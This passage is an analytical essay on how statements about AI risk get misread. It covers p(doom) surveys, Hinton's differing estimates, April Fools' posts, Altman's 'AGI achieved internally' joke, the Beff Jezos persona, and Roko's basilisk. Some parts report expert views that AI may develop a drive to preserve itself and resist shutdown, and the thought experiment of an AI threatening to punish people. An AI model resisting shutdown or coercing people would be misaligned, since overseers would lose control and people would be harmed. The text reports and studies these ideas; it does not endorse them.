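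A percentage reported as a probability may be the answer to a different question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by then. It reported the answers as the chance of each scenario, for example a 23% chance of "rapid" progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, an EA Forum post, explains why this was wrong. An expert who thinks 30% of the panel will choose a scenario answers 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that figure. The institute defended the method at first, but in December 2025 it corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Since even professional forecasters can misreport what they asked, readers should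 be cautious about a percentage in a forum comment that doesn't include the question it answers.

### Two pictures of the same risk

Experts may give different numbers because they imagine different things when asked the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that we can always switch it off if it behaves badly. Those in the other see future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers' average agreement with the claim about switching AI off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics' was 2.93.

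Field found that 63% of the experts had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that explaining the concepts would help, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

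Two people can give the same low p(doom) for different reasons. One person who writes "0.1%" may have gone through the argument and concluded that people will manage the danger, while another may think the whole scenario is confused. A new argument about AI self-preservation might change the first person's mind but only annoy the second.

### "Fifty-fifty" and "I don't know"

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people who answer "50" to a question about probability sometimes mean only that they have no idea. They found more of these answers when people had to supply a number themselves than when they could mark a scale. People writing forum comments or speaking on podcasts usually supply their own numbers too, so a "50%" there may also mean that the person has no idea.

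Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave a p(doom) of 50% in 2024, "given an undefined time period", and called the outcome a coin toss. He may have weighed the evidence and found it balanced, but he may just as easily have meant that he didn't know. Kestin and Soares labelled their middle range "roughly a coin flip", and some people probably chose it because they were unsure.

Saying 50% to express ignorance also gives different results depending on where one says it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the catastrophe into steps. Let p₁ be the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ that its goals then conflict with human wellbeing, and p₄ that its goals start out good but it can't correct them when they later go wrong. Then

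p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

In Growiec and Prettner's "radically agnostic" scenario, all four probabilities are 0.5, which gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Someone equally ignorant who treated doom as a single question would say 50%, and someone who gave 50% to each of ten steps that all had to happen would get about 0.1%. So when a person has no real view, their number mostly reflects how they, or the interviewer, divided up the question.

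Legg did better in his 2011 LessWrong interview by admitting that he didn't know. The interviewer asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", and Legg himself added the time frame, within a year of something like human-level AI. He answered "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He was more confident about a related question, calling prolonged human suffering "quite unlikely" because he thought a superintelligent machine that wanted to get rid of us would do so efficiently. A coder who applied Armstrong's midpoint rule for dates to Legg's range would record 27.5%, even though Legg had declined to give a precise number.

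Jan Leike, who then helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, gave a similarly wide range in 2023. His interviewer had offered "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" as a personal guess, and Leike said he would probably give the same range, which is much easier than producing his own numbers.

### Hinton's own estimate and the one he gives in public

Even when a speaker gives a clear number for a clear event, it may be either their independent impression or their all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what others think. Speakers rarely say which they mean, but Geoffrey Hinton gave both in a 2024 talk.

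Hinton said he thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said 10 to 20% was a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know". So his independent impression was above 50%, and his all-things-considered view was 10 to 20%.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes only the beginning, in which Hinton says the risk "is more than 50 percent". The words are substantially his, and the page correctly introduces them as his personal estimate. But a visitor would naturally conclude that Hinton, all things considered, thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not, and he said otherwise in his next two sentences.

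The website lists people one by one to show what each of them thinks, so it needed to give both numbers, or at least label the one it chose. Its choice of independent impressions would make sense if it were combining the opinions of many experts, for the same reason that the players in Barnett's logic team should each vote for their own answer. If ten experts who disagreed strongly all reported the average of everyone's opinion, their answers would be much the same, and an observer would mistake them for ten separate confirmations.

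The 10 to 20% figure depends on how well Hinton knows what others think. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who were strongly concerned about AI expected other participants' long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. If Hinton made the same mistake, he adjusted too little. "Everybody I know" is also an unusual group for Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI.

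Hinton's numbers elsewhere don't settle the matter. PauseAI notes that he recently said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%. An older version of PauseAI's list describes his figure as the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". A bad outcome for humanity need not be extinction, and only the extinction figure has a time limit. He may have become more worried between these statements, answered different questions, or given his own impression on one day and his all-things-considered view on another. A graph of "Hinton's p(doom) over time" would show a change in any of these cases.

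### How a remark becomes data

PauseAI warns that people on its list don't all use the same definition, and that many don't specify a time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". The warning is at the top of the page and gets left out when the numbers are quoted elsewhere. The 2026 page also lacks two notes that used to appear beside individual entries. In an older version of the list, PauseAI explained beside Christiano's name that "Cumulative risks go to 50% when you get to human-level AI". It also once noted that the number from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "Specifically means AI takeover".

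Growiec and Prettner took most of the individual estimates in their paper, first posted in March 2025, from this list. They say that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century, which is narrower than PauseAI's definition. They put both Hinton and Christiano at "about 50%". For Christiano, that is close to the 46% he gave for humanity irreversibly messing up its future, but far from the 20% he gave for most people dying. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an AI safety FAQ, lists him at 20%.

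Other entries changed in smaller ways. PauseAI's note on Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks such fears are misplaced, says that doom is "less likely than an asteroid". Growiec and Prettner list his estimate as below 0.01% in their table but as "a confident 0%" in their text. They write in the present tense that Legg "quotes 5-50%", though he gave that range in 2011, right after saying "I don't know". They also report Ord's estimate as a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. AI Impacts lists the AI part as existential catastrophe by 2120, and Growiec and Prettner explain in a footnote that Ord's existential risks include futures in which people survive.

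None of this undermines their main argument, because they don't try to predict the risk. They ask how much of it a wise planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove it. They also say that the values of p₁ to p₄ are their own illustrations and shouldn't be attributed to the people in the table. This caution is important because the "radically agnostic" row ends with Yoshua Bengio's name, and his 20% didn't express radical agnosticism. He had said in 2023 that he kept asking people to convince him not to worry, and that nobody had managed it. But someone will eventually cite the table instead of the interviews, because a table in an economics journal looks like evidence.

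People who know that probability estimates may not be comparable often compare them anyway, which is understandable because the alternative is often to say nothing. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, a commenter wrote that most estimates "aren't directly comparable", then said that he or she would mostly ignore this and compare them.

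### Are the numbers beliefs?

One reason to take the numbers seriously is that people stick to them. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued for four months and could earn money for persuading others, yet neither side changed the other's estimates much. People don't usually spend that long defending a number they made up on the spot. Karger and his co-authors suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm their views. That would make their estimates less accurate, but it wouldn't make the participants less sincere.

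Numbers also let readers catch misunderstandings. "Probably not" means different things to different people, and readers can check whether Ord's two statements fit together only because he gave figures. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Yudkowsky thought it would be "crazy" for people to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever saying how likely they think it is. Grace argues more modestly that even rough guesses disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

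Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), although many people associate it with him. One LessWrong writer had assumed that he more or less coined the idea and was surprised to find him complaining about it. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. As early as 2008, he advised against producing probabilities by methods that don't involve numbers, on the principle that "numbers should come from numbers". In his view, then, a p(doom) can poorly represent a belief that was never numerical.

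The book's website adds that a single number hides what people think humanity can do. One person says 80% because they think nobody could prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think people could but won't. It also says that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards", without seeming to feel what the numbers mean. This is a reason to doubt that the numbers are beliefs. Someone who mentions a 10% chance of everyone dying over drinks, as an interesting fact about themselves, is either unusually calm or not quite stating what they believe. Yet the same page collects a dozen such numbers and presents them as evidence that experts see an emergency.

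Someone who has written about AI risk for years and says 20% almost certainly doesn't believe 1 in 15 million, and their view differs from that of a colleague who says 0.1% about the same event and period. A difference between 20% and 30% is very weak evidence that two people disagree, since a different wording, mood or interviewer could produce it. Among people who have barely considered the subject, even the difference between 5% and one in a million may result only from how the question was asked.

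A usable record of a p(doom) therefore has to keep the parts of the statement that give the number its meaning. Here are some of the statements discussed above:

| Speaker and year | Number | Event | Period | Condition or kind of credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction from badly done AI | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Said he didn't know |
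| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By 2120 | None |
| Ord, 2020 | 20% | Humanity doesn't survive in charge of its future | Not stated | If something smarter than us appears this century |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI | If someone builds it |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | If someone builds it |
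| Hinton, 2024 | More than 50% | "Existential threat" | Not stated | Independent impression |
| Hinton, 2024 | 10 to 20% | "Existential threat" | Not stated | All-things-considered view |

The record should also include the speaker's exact words, the question they were answering, any scale or examples they saw, and a link to the source. Where a speaker left something out, the cell should say so rather than contain a plausible guess, because small guesses can have large effects. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* does not convert AI researchers' answer of 10% into a yearly risk because the question had no date. A 10% risk spread evenly over 78 years is about 0.14% a year, while the same risk over ten years is about 1% a year.

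Writers can explain much of what they mean by a probability themselves. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) tried to state every assumption, and said at the start that he wasn't confident his answer was right. On its own, 2.76% would make him seem sure to within a hundredth of a percentage point. His explanation lets a reader see which assumptions he was least sure of, and ask whether he ever bet on any of them.

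## Cases of jokes and provocation taken as statements of belief

Robins explained his 2.76% so thoroughly that he clearly wasn't joking. Other writers on AI risk made some of their best-known statements on April Fools' Day, on a forum where people were already trading rumours, or under the name of an invented character, so readers had to decide how seriously to take them.

### "Death With Dignity"

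On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post called *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He writes at the start that humanity is obviously not going to solve the alignment problem (how to give a powerful AI goals that are safe for people), or even try very hard. Since survival is out of reach, he continues, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky gives dignity a unit. If p is humanity's chance of survival, dignity is measured on the scale of its log odds:

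log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

A project earns one bit of dignity by doubling the odds of survival. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% is worth about one bit, while raising it from 50% to 51% is worth only about 0.06. So someone who thinks survival very unlikely still has a reason to work on it. Yudkowsky's own example is a project that doubles the chance "from 0% to 0%". He must have meant a chance too small to be worth writing out, since exactly zero has no log odds and stays at zero when doubled.

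Most of the post answers questions from an imaginary reader. Yudkowsky says that dying with dignity doesn't mean giving up, because giving up would lower the odds of survival. He also rejects the argument that people should stake everything on an almost certainly hopeless scheme because everyone dies anyway if it fails; people who did that, he says, would be living in a world they had made up. He refuses to lie to keep people calm, because nobody could then rely on what good people say. He mentions that he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival had seemed closer to 50%.

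In the sixth question, an imaginary reader points out the date and asks whether all this is just an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then calls it "a preview of what might be needful to say later", if things get that desperate. The reader is relieved, then confused, and asks how to decide which of the two worlds to live in. Yudkowsky replies that the way to decide is to work out what is true and let nothing else influence the decision.

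Just before this exchange, Yudkowsky discusses people who might panic if they heard him speak plainly, and says that one should offer them "an easy line of retreat". The joke is that line of retreat, and he apparently wanted some readers to believe it and others to see through it.

### How readers took it

The post drew more than 500 comments, and many replies argued with it as a serious proposal. One of the most prominent swore at the idea and said that adopting it would amount to giving up. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply post, lists three claims it attributes to Yudkowsky: that humanity is very likely doomed, that people should maximize the log odds of survival, and that "dying with dignity" is the right mindset for doing so. It disputes only the third. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents Yudkowsky's post as an answer to a real psychological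 problem, that people who think they have no decent chance of success often do nothing.

Others were less sure. One commenter compared his own view with that of Yudkowsky, "or his April first identity, I guess". Another asked "completely seriously" how people could help, now that MIRI had changed its strategy.

A MIRI colleague then said, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had both endorsed, that the post honestly described how pessimistic Yudkowsky was and that only the title and the answer to the sixth question were jokes. "Death with dignity" is a way of thinking about a bad situation, not really a strategy, and MIRI had not told its staff to adopt it. The reader who offered to help with the new strategy had taken the whole post seriously, including the joke in its title.

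The comment also addressed what the title might imply about MIRI. The leadership did, on balance, think humanity's chances were very low, but not all the researchers put them below 5%. In a survey a year earlier, the five respondents had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. So a post that appeared to speak for an organisation is poor evidence of what its individual members believed. When MIRI did describe a change of strategy, in January 2024, it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

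The person who received this explanation was grateful but objected that the confusion was unsurprising, since the post contained jokes about which of its parts were jokes. The complaint is fair about the title, because nothing in the post shows that MIRI had no such strategy, and readers normally expect an announcement in an organisation's name to be true. It is less convincing about the sixth answer, because the remark about a line of retreat reveals the joke. But that remark comes only after a great deal of text, and writers tend to overestimate how well their tone comes across, as the e-mail experiments showed.

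### What he had said in November

Better evidence comes from a discussion that MIRI had published five months earlier, in November 2021. An anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign AI safety researchers if he were in charge. He first replied "I don't know". He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the best hope was some surprise that proved his picture of the problem wrong, and that preparing for it would probably look like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", meaning in the future he expected.

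The two texts also agree in detail. In November he said that Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, and that Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, would get "far too little done far too late". In April he wrote that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working and that Olah's research would at best produce a speculative warning, which managers would ignore.

Nobody in the November discussion had a reason to joke, because the question was practical and his answer could have affected what people worked on. A less pessimistic writer might have published the April post as a parody, but would be very unlikely to have given those answers in a working discussion. The November text is therefore much stronger evidence of what he believed.

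The November discussion is also better evidence than the endorsed comment. Yudkowsky and Soares approved that comment after people had reacted to the post, when they might have wanted to tidy up what he had meant. The November answers came before the controversy, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit it. They may also explain why he was so careless about the date. A commenter who agreed that he shouldn't have framed the post as an April Fools' joke guessed that he hadn't expected it to have much impact, because he had already said more or less the same thing in a widely read post.

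Neither text gives Yudkowsky's credence as a number. The endorsed comment says that "0% probability" wasn't strictly literal and that he often writes this way. A coder who entered his p(doom) as 100% would be treating a figure of speech as a literal estimate.

### April Fools' posts in an archive

LessWrong's *April Fool's* page collects the site's joke posts for 1 April and suggests thinking of the day as "Notice Your Surprise" day. It asks people to wait until 2 April before adding new posts, so as not to spoil the surprise. The posts are therefore unlabelled on the day itself, and stay that way unless somebody remembers to add the label later.

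Other LessWrong posts from 1 April 2022 included an announcement of a reality TV show for effective altruists. Anyone who had just read that would reasonably have suspected that Yudkowsky's post was a joke too. Yet a copy of the collection that runs to April 2025 doesn't list "Death With Dignity", though it includes a 2024 post called "Death with Awesomeness".

Excluding everything dated 1 April would discard one of Yudkowsky's frankest statements about humanity's chances, and it would still miss some jokes. "The case for creating unaligned superintelligence", which is in the collection, is dated 2 April 2025, perhaps only because of time zones. The collection also includes a 2023 post titled "Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology." A critic searching the site for extreme opinions could take either title as a sincere belief, because search results don't show what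 else was on the front page that day.

### "AGI has been achieved internally"

In September 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on r/singularity, a Reddit forum about advanced AI, that "agi has been achieved internally". According to DailyAI, he soon edited the comment to add "obviously this is just memeing, y'all have no chill" and to say that when OpenAI did achieve AGI, it wouldn't announce it in a Reddit comment.

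The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* traces his wording to "Jimmy Apples", an anonymous account that had posted the same sentence on Twitter on 18 September, about a week earlier. Forum regulars who had followed the rumour could recognise the quotation, but to anyone else it was a flat statement of fact from one of the few people who would know. As with the missing angle bracket, nothing in the comment marked the words as somebody else's.

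News outlets reported the edit, but some gave it much more prominence than others. DailyAI called the comment a joke and said that many people had accused Altman of trolling. *Sam Altman teases AGI* (Cheung, 2023) also called it trolling, but its headline suggested that Altman was hinting at a real product. Samaa TV wrote that Altman had "confidently stated" the claim and mentioned his edit only further down. The web address of its story still contains the words "announces human level ai breakthrough", so someone who saw only the link would have thought the announcement was real.

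Some people took seriously the rumour that Altman was joking about. Radlib4, a LessWrong user, invited others to investigate it and estimate how likely it was to be true. The result, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, concludes that the anonymous account was a credible insider. Altman's comment couldn't confirm that, since he was only repeating what the account had posted.

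The edit isn't strong evidence by itself that Altman was joking, because an executive who had let slip a secret would also have said he was joking. The borrowed wording is better evidence, because people who reveal secrets don't usually do it by repeating the wording of recent gossip. Altman also denied the claim in earnest later. When similar rumours spread in January 2025, he complained that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI, as Fortune (2025) reports. If OpenAI hadn't built it by then, it hadn't done so in 2023 either.

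Altman has since suggested that AGI may have "whooshed by" with little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. Reading the Reddit comment as an early confession of this would be a mistake, because it would project a later meaning onto an earlier statement (Skinner's "mythology of prolepsis") and rely on a looser idea of AGI than the one people were excited about in 2023.

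### Beff Jezos

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. Supporters mock people who want to slow AI down as "decels". The movement's best-known advocate posted anonymously on X as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded the AI hardware company Extropic (Fortune, 2023).

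People disagreed about what kind of writing Guillaume Verdon was posting as Beff Jezos. Pirate Wires (2023) described Beff Jezos as a "tech positivity" account. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* counts him among Twitter's "shitposters", people who post crude or absurd things to get a reaction. It adds that the investor Marc Andreessen turned the same position into a formal manifesto and named the account a "patron saint". Some critics took Verdon entirely at his word and accused him of supporting things that he thought would probably kill everyone.

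In December 2023 Verdon told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had wanted the account as a relief from being accountable for everything he said, and as a place to experiment with ideas (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). According to Studio Dirt, he told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the persona's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified".

He gave a more strategic account in a 2026 interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He said that worry about AI was the only ideology he had found in the Bay Area, so he needed to take the opposite extreme, wherever his own opinions lay between safety and unlimited acceleration. He called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" but denied that it was "kayfabe or LARP", the pretence of professional wrestlers or live role-players. He said that nuanced posts got few readers, whereas he could write a hundred short ones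 a day. He saw this as a war for space in people's minds, which would influence policy.

These explanations call for different corrections. If Verdon was experimenting, a given post may contain an idea that he dropped a week later. If he was exaggerating to shift the debate, his posts show which side he was on but overstate how extreme his views were. Each explanation could be true of some posts. He gave both after Forbes had exposed him, when, as the head of a young company, he had good reasons to seem reasonable.

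His longer statements help to separate his opinions from the act. The slogan "accelerate or die" sounds like a threat, but in the 2026 interview he explained it as a claim about evolution, that people and societies that don't adapt lose out to those that do. He still preferred no regulation of AI for now, though he had come to think that some central control was useful. On these subjects, his own views were fairly close to those of the character he played.

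The critics were partly right about extinction. The e/acc manifesto, which Verdon wrote with another anonymous account, states that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence matters whether or not it runs on human brains. He repeated the idea in both interviews. But he told Fridman that the likeliest future was one in which people augment themselves with AI, and he doubted that machines alone would displace augmented people. His statements suggest that he doesn't think the future has to belong to biological humans, but they don't show that he expects acceleration to kill them.

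The persona's tone and comparisons are the least reliable evidence of what Verdon believed. The account once called Extropic an "AI Manhattan Project" and boasted that people would try to ban what the company was building if they knew about it. But in 2026 Verdon said he detested comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons.

Verdon's claims that the future will be grand are also weak evidence of how likely he thinks a good outcome is, because he makes them partly to bring that future about. He believes in "hyperstition", the idea that expecting a future makes it more likely to happen, and he told Fridman that he had set out to engineer a movement of "viral optimism". He declined to give Fridman a p(doom), so there is no number to check his claims against.

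### Does a joke reveal what its author believes?

Yudkowsky presented a serious claim as a joke, Altman made a joke that read like a serious claim, and Verdon deliberately left it unclear whether he was serious. Yudkowsky and Altman both said they were joking, Yudkowsky with "Why, of course!" when asked and Altman with the word "obviously", so their own descriptions don't distinguish the two cases. The best evidence that Altman was joking and Yudkowsky mostly wasn't is what each of them said in earnest at other times.

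Many people think a joke reveals what its author believes, even when it really is a joke. After explaining that Altman was joking and that OpenAI had not achieved AGI, The Algorithmic Bridge's writer added "Or has it?". They are sometimes right, and one of Verdon's jokes did express a belief. When Hsu asked him what he says to people who fear that AI will kill everyone, Verdon said he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder, then took it back with "No, no". Hsu remarked that most of them do have one, and Verdon agreed. He had made the same point seriously in 2023, when he told Fridman that more neurotic people dwell on bad futures and so overestimate the risk.

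But we know that only because he also said it seriously. A joke by itself shows what its author expected the audience to recognise. Altman's comment shows that he knew about the rumour and thought the forum did too. The title of Yudkowsky's post works as a joke because readers already thought of MIRI as gloomy, and it would have worked just as well if a cheerful rival had written it to mock him.

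The reply is closer to the truth, but it goes too far if it means that jokes are never evidence. A joke, like other text, is evidence of a belief if people who hold the belief are more likely to write it than people who don't. Jokes about doom often fail this test, because sceptics make them to mock the idea and frightened people also make them, as a way to cope. Altman's joke is probably slight evidence against the rumour, since the head of a company that had secretly built AGI would have had strong reason to avoid the subject.

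Jokes can also become serious later. While still at Google, Verdon started a side business selling NFTs, or digital collectibles, as an April Fools' joke, and kept it going when it made real money. He said it had been "meta-ironic" and "then became post-ironic". If someone had asked him whether he meant it, his honest answer could have been different in the first week than after the money came in.

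## Cases of thought experiments and in-group terms read as plans or convictions

Readers can mistake a thought experiment's premise for a conviction, or an extreme example for a plan. Roko's basilisk, "burn all GPUs" and the paperclip maximizer, all famous ideas from writing about AI risk, are easy to misread this way. Looking for signs of a joke doesn't help, because writers usually mean thought experiments seriously.

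### What Roko argued

On 23 July 2010 the LessWrong user Roko published a post about the burdens of people who give money to prevent an AI catastrophe. It built on two of Yudkowsky's ideas. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was his proposal that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humans want while leaving room for moral progress. Timeless decision theory was his attempt to work out how agents should choose when they can predict each other.

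*Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's own account of the affair, explains timeless decision theory with a game. Two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, but a player who defects alone gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so standard decision theory recommends it. But someone who plays against an exact copy of themselves knows that both will make the same move, so they are choosing between $10 and $1. Timeless decision theory therefore recommends cooperating, even if the copy lives at another time.

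Roko thought that a future AI could use the same kind of connection to make threats:

1. An AI with CEV as its goal would want to exist as soon as possible, because people die every day whom it could have saved.
2. People who know about the risks from AI can bring that day forward by donating money.
3. If these people can predict what the AI will do, a policy of punishing those who gave too little would push them to give more. The AI would then have a reason to adopt the policy, although it can't cause anything in its own past.
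4. The AI may therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about the risk and gave less than all their disposable income.
5. People who have thought about this possibility can predict the AI best, so they are its likeliest targets.

Because of the last step, just reading the argument would seem to put the reader in danger. Another user named the argument "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, after a science fiction story about an image that harms anyone who sees it.

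Roko called this an "ominous possibility" and concluded that nobody should build an AI with CEV as its goal. In the comments he proposed replacing CEV with a goal that couldn't lead an AI to punish people for doing too little, and said he was on the side of "the mob with pitchforks". Many later accounts reverse his position. RationalWiki often mocks LessWrong, and its critical article *Roko's basilisk* introduces the idea as a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible rewards and punishments are so large. On that reading, Roko was urging people to fund the AI. Much further down, the article correctly reports that he wanted to change the AI's goal.

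Roko's claim is easy to misread because it was conditional. "If we build this AI, it will punish people who didn't help" could be a reason to help or a reason not to build it. Retellings also tend to drop the condition. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes Roko as asking what we should do if we are certain that AI will become all-powerful, but he had written "if a positive singularity does occur".

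Roko did take the idea seriously enough to look for a way out. He suggested buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to donate the winnings, on the theory that some copy of the buyer, in another branch of a quantum universe, would win and so satisfy the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". A few months later he wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and put the probability of the harm he feared at something like 1 in 500. If that figure is a fair guide, even he thought the punishment very unlikely, but terrible enough to worry about anyway. By 2020 he was arguing that the basilisk fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager, since the many possible gods, or AIs, could make conflicting demands.

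### What Yudkowsky objected to

Yudkowsky deleted the post within about four hours. He first left a furious comment, partly in capital letters, that called Roko an idiot and told him not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only this could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He wrote that the right policy was to accept good bargains with such distant agents and ignore all their blackmail. He said he was removing the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving any superintelligence that motive. But he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them in detail knew enough to be in danger, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

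Singler (2016), in *Don't read this post*, quotes the notice Eliezer Yudkowsky left in place of Roko's post on LessWrong. It said the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which would justify removing it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". The ban on the topic lasted more than five years.

In later comments on Reddit, Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him "for a fraction of a second" that Roko was right about CEV. He had been shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said he deleted the post because some unknown variant of the idea might be dangerous and no variant could do readers any good. He also argued that the basilisk wouldn't work, because an AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying out the threat and would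 rather have people believe it while saving its resources. And he thought nobody on Earth knew enough about such an AI to be blackmailed by it, even if they tried.

His 2010 comment mostly supports this account. He wrote about superintelligences in general, said that Roko had "potentially" increased their motive, and never claimed that an AI with CEV as its goal would torture anyone. But he also complained that Roko had been clever enough to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" and not clever enough to keep quiet about it. He sounds more worried there about this particular idea than he later remembered being.

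### What LessWrong's members believed

It is best to separate three claims about the community: that its members thought the argument was sound, thought discussing it was risky, and were afraid of it. Yudkowsky's comment and notice are good evidence that he thought discussion was risky and believed some readers were afraid. Critics often used them as evidence that everyone on the site thought the argument was sound. An early RationalWiki passage described the deletions and added, "Yes they really do believe that."

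LessWrong's response is that nobody who repeats this claim has offered any evidence for it except the moderation itself. The objection is right, even though the site has an obvious interest in making it. A moderator who removes anything that might hurt readers would have removed Roko's post whether or not he thought the argument worked, so the deletion is very weak evidence that he did. It is even weaker evidence about the commenters, most of whom rejected the argument. The ban then hid those rejections, so outsiders could see little except the moderator's response in capital letters.

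David Auerbach's 2014 Slate article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", was more careful than its title suggests. Auerbach explained that Yudkowsky had banned discussion of the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he thought the basilisk would ever exist. But he also wrote, without giving evidence, that at least some members held all the beliefs the threat needed to work.

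The evidence that Roko's basilisk frightened people is better than the evidence that they believed it. Roko had mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) who had "terrible nightmares". RationalWiki's editors began their article after distressed LessWrong readers e-mailed them for help. According to the article, some of these readers were fairly sure the idea was silly, so it could distress people who didn't believe it.

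Later accounts made the fear over Roko's post sound greater. In his comment, Yudkowsky quoted Roko's sentence about the nightmares before answering it. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* prints the sentence as Yudkowsky's own, so he appears to be reporting the nightmares himself. Slate reported that Yudkowsky said Roko had given several users nightmares and driven them to the point of breakdown. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces a passage that repeats Slate's line, then asks what "terrorized all these True Believers". The deletion notice had mentioned harm to some readers, so "several" has some basis, but nobody had shown that the frightened readers were believers.

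Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, was more cautious. She announced that her paper would examine how closely the argument resembles theological ones, not judge its logic. She also noted that members had dismissed it as badly flawed, or as a way to get people to donate. The abstract of the published version, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, describes "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, a well-supported claim about fear. But Singler calls the AI "hypothetical, but inevitable", as RationalWiki does, although Roko had only written "if".

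It is easy to read too much into her term "implicit religion". The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* quotes her remark that an openly secular community is adopting religious "narratives and tropes", then refers in the next sentence to "the rise of believers in a godlike AI". A story can be structured like a sermon about hell even if no one in the audience believes it. The resemblance may even have helped LessWrong's members, many of them atheists, see what was wrong with the argument.

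In 2016 a survey of current and former LessWrong readers finally asked them. Its questions roughly match the three claims:

| Claim | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The argument was sound | Is Roko's argument correct? | 5% yes; another 23% yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons |
| Discussing it was risky | Are thought experiments like this dangerous? | 13% yes, for reasons of decision theory |
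| Members feared it | Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about it? | 21% yes, more than half of them only because they worry about everything |

Only 75 people accepted the argument without reservation, and eight of them had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was. About four times as many had felt some anxiety. Another 17% considered such thought experiments dangerous because they make everyone involved look foolish.

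The survey was voluntary and came six years after the post, so it can't show exactly what members thought in 2010, but it is still much better evidence than the ban. RationalWiki cites the anxiety figures as a sign of "ongoing concern", but they include anyone who said they had ever been anxious. The share who said they were worried at the time of the survey was lower, between 5% and 6%.

### "Burn all GPUs"

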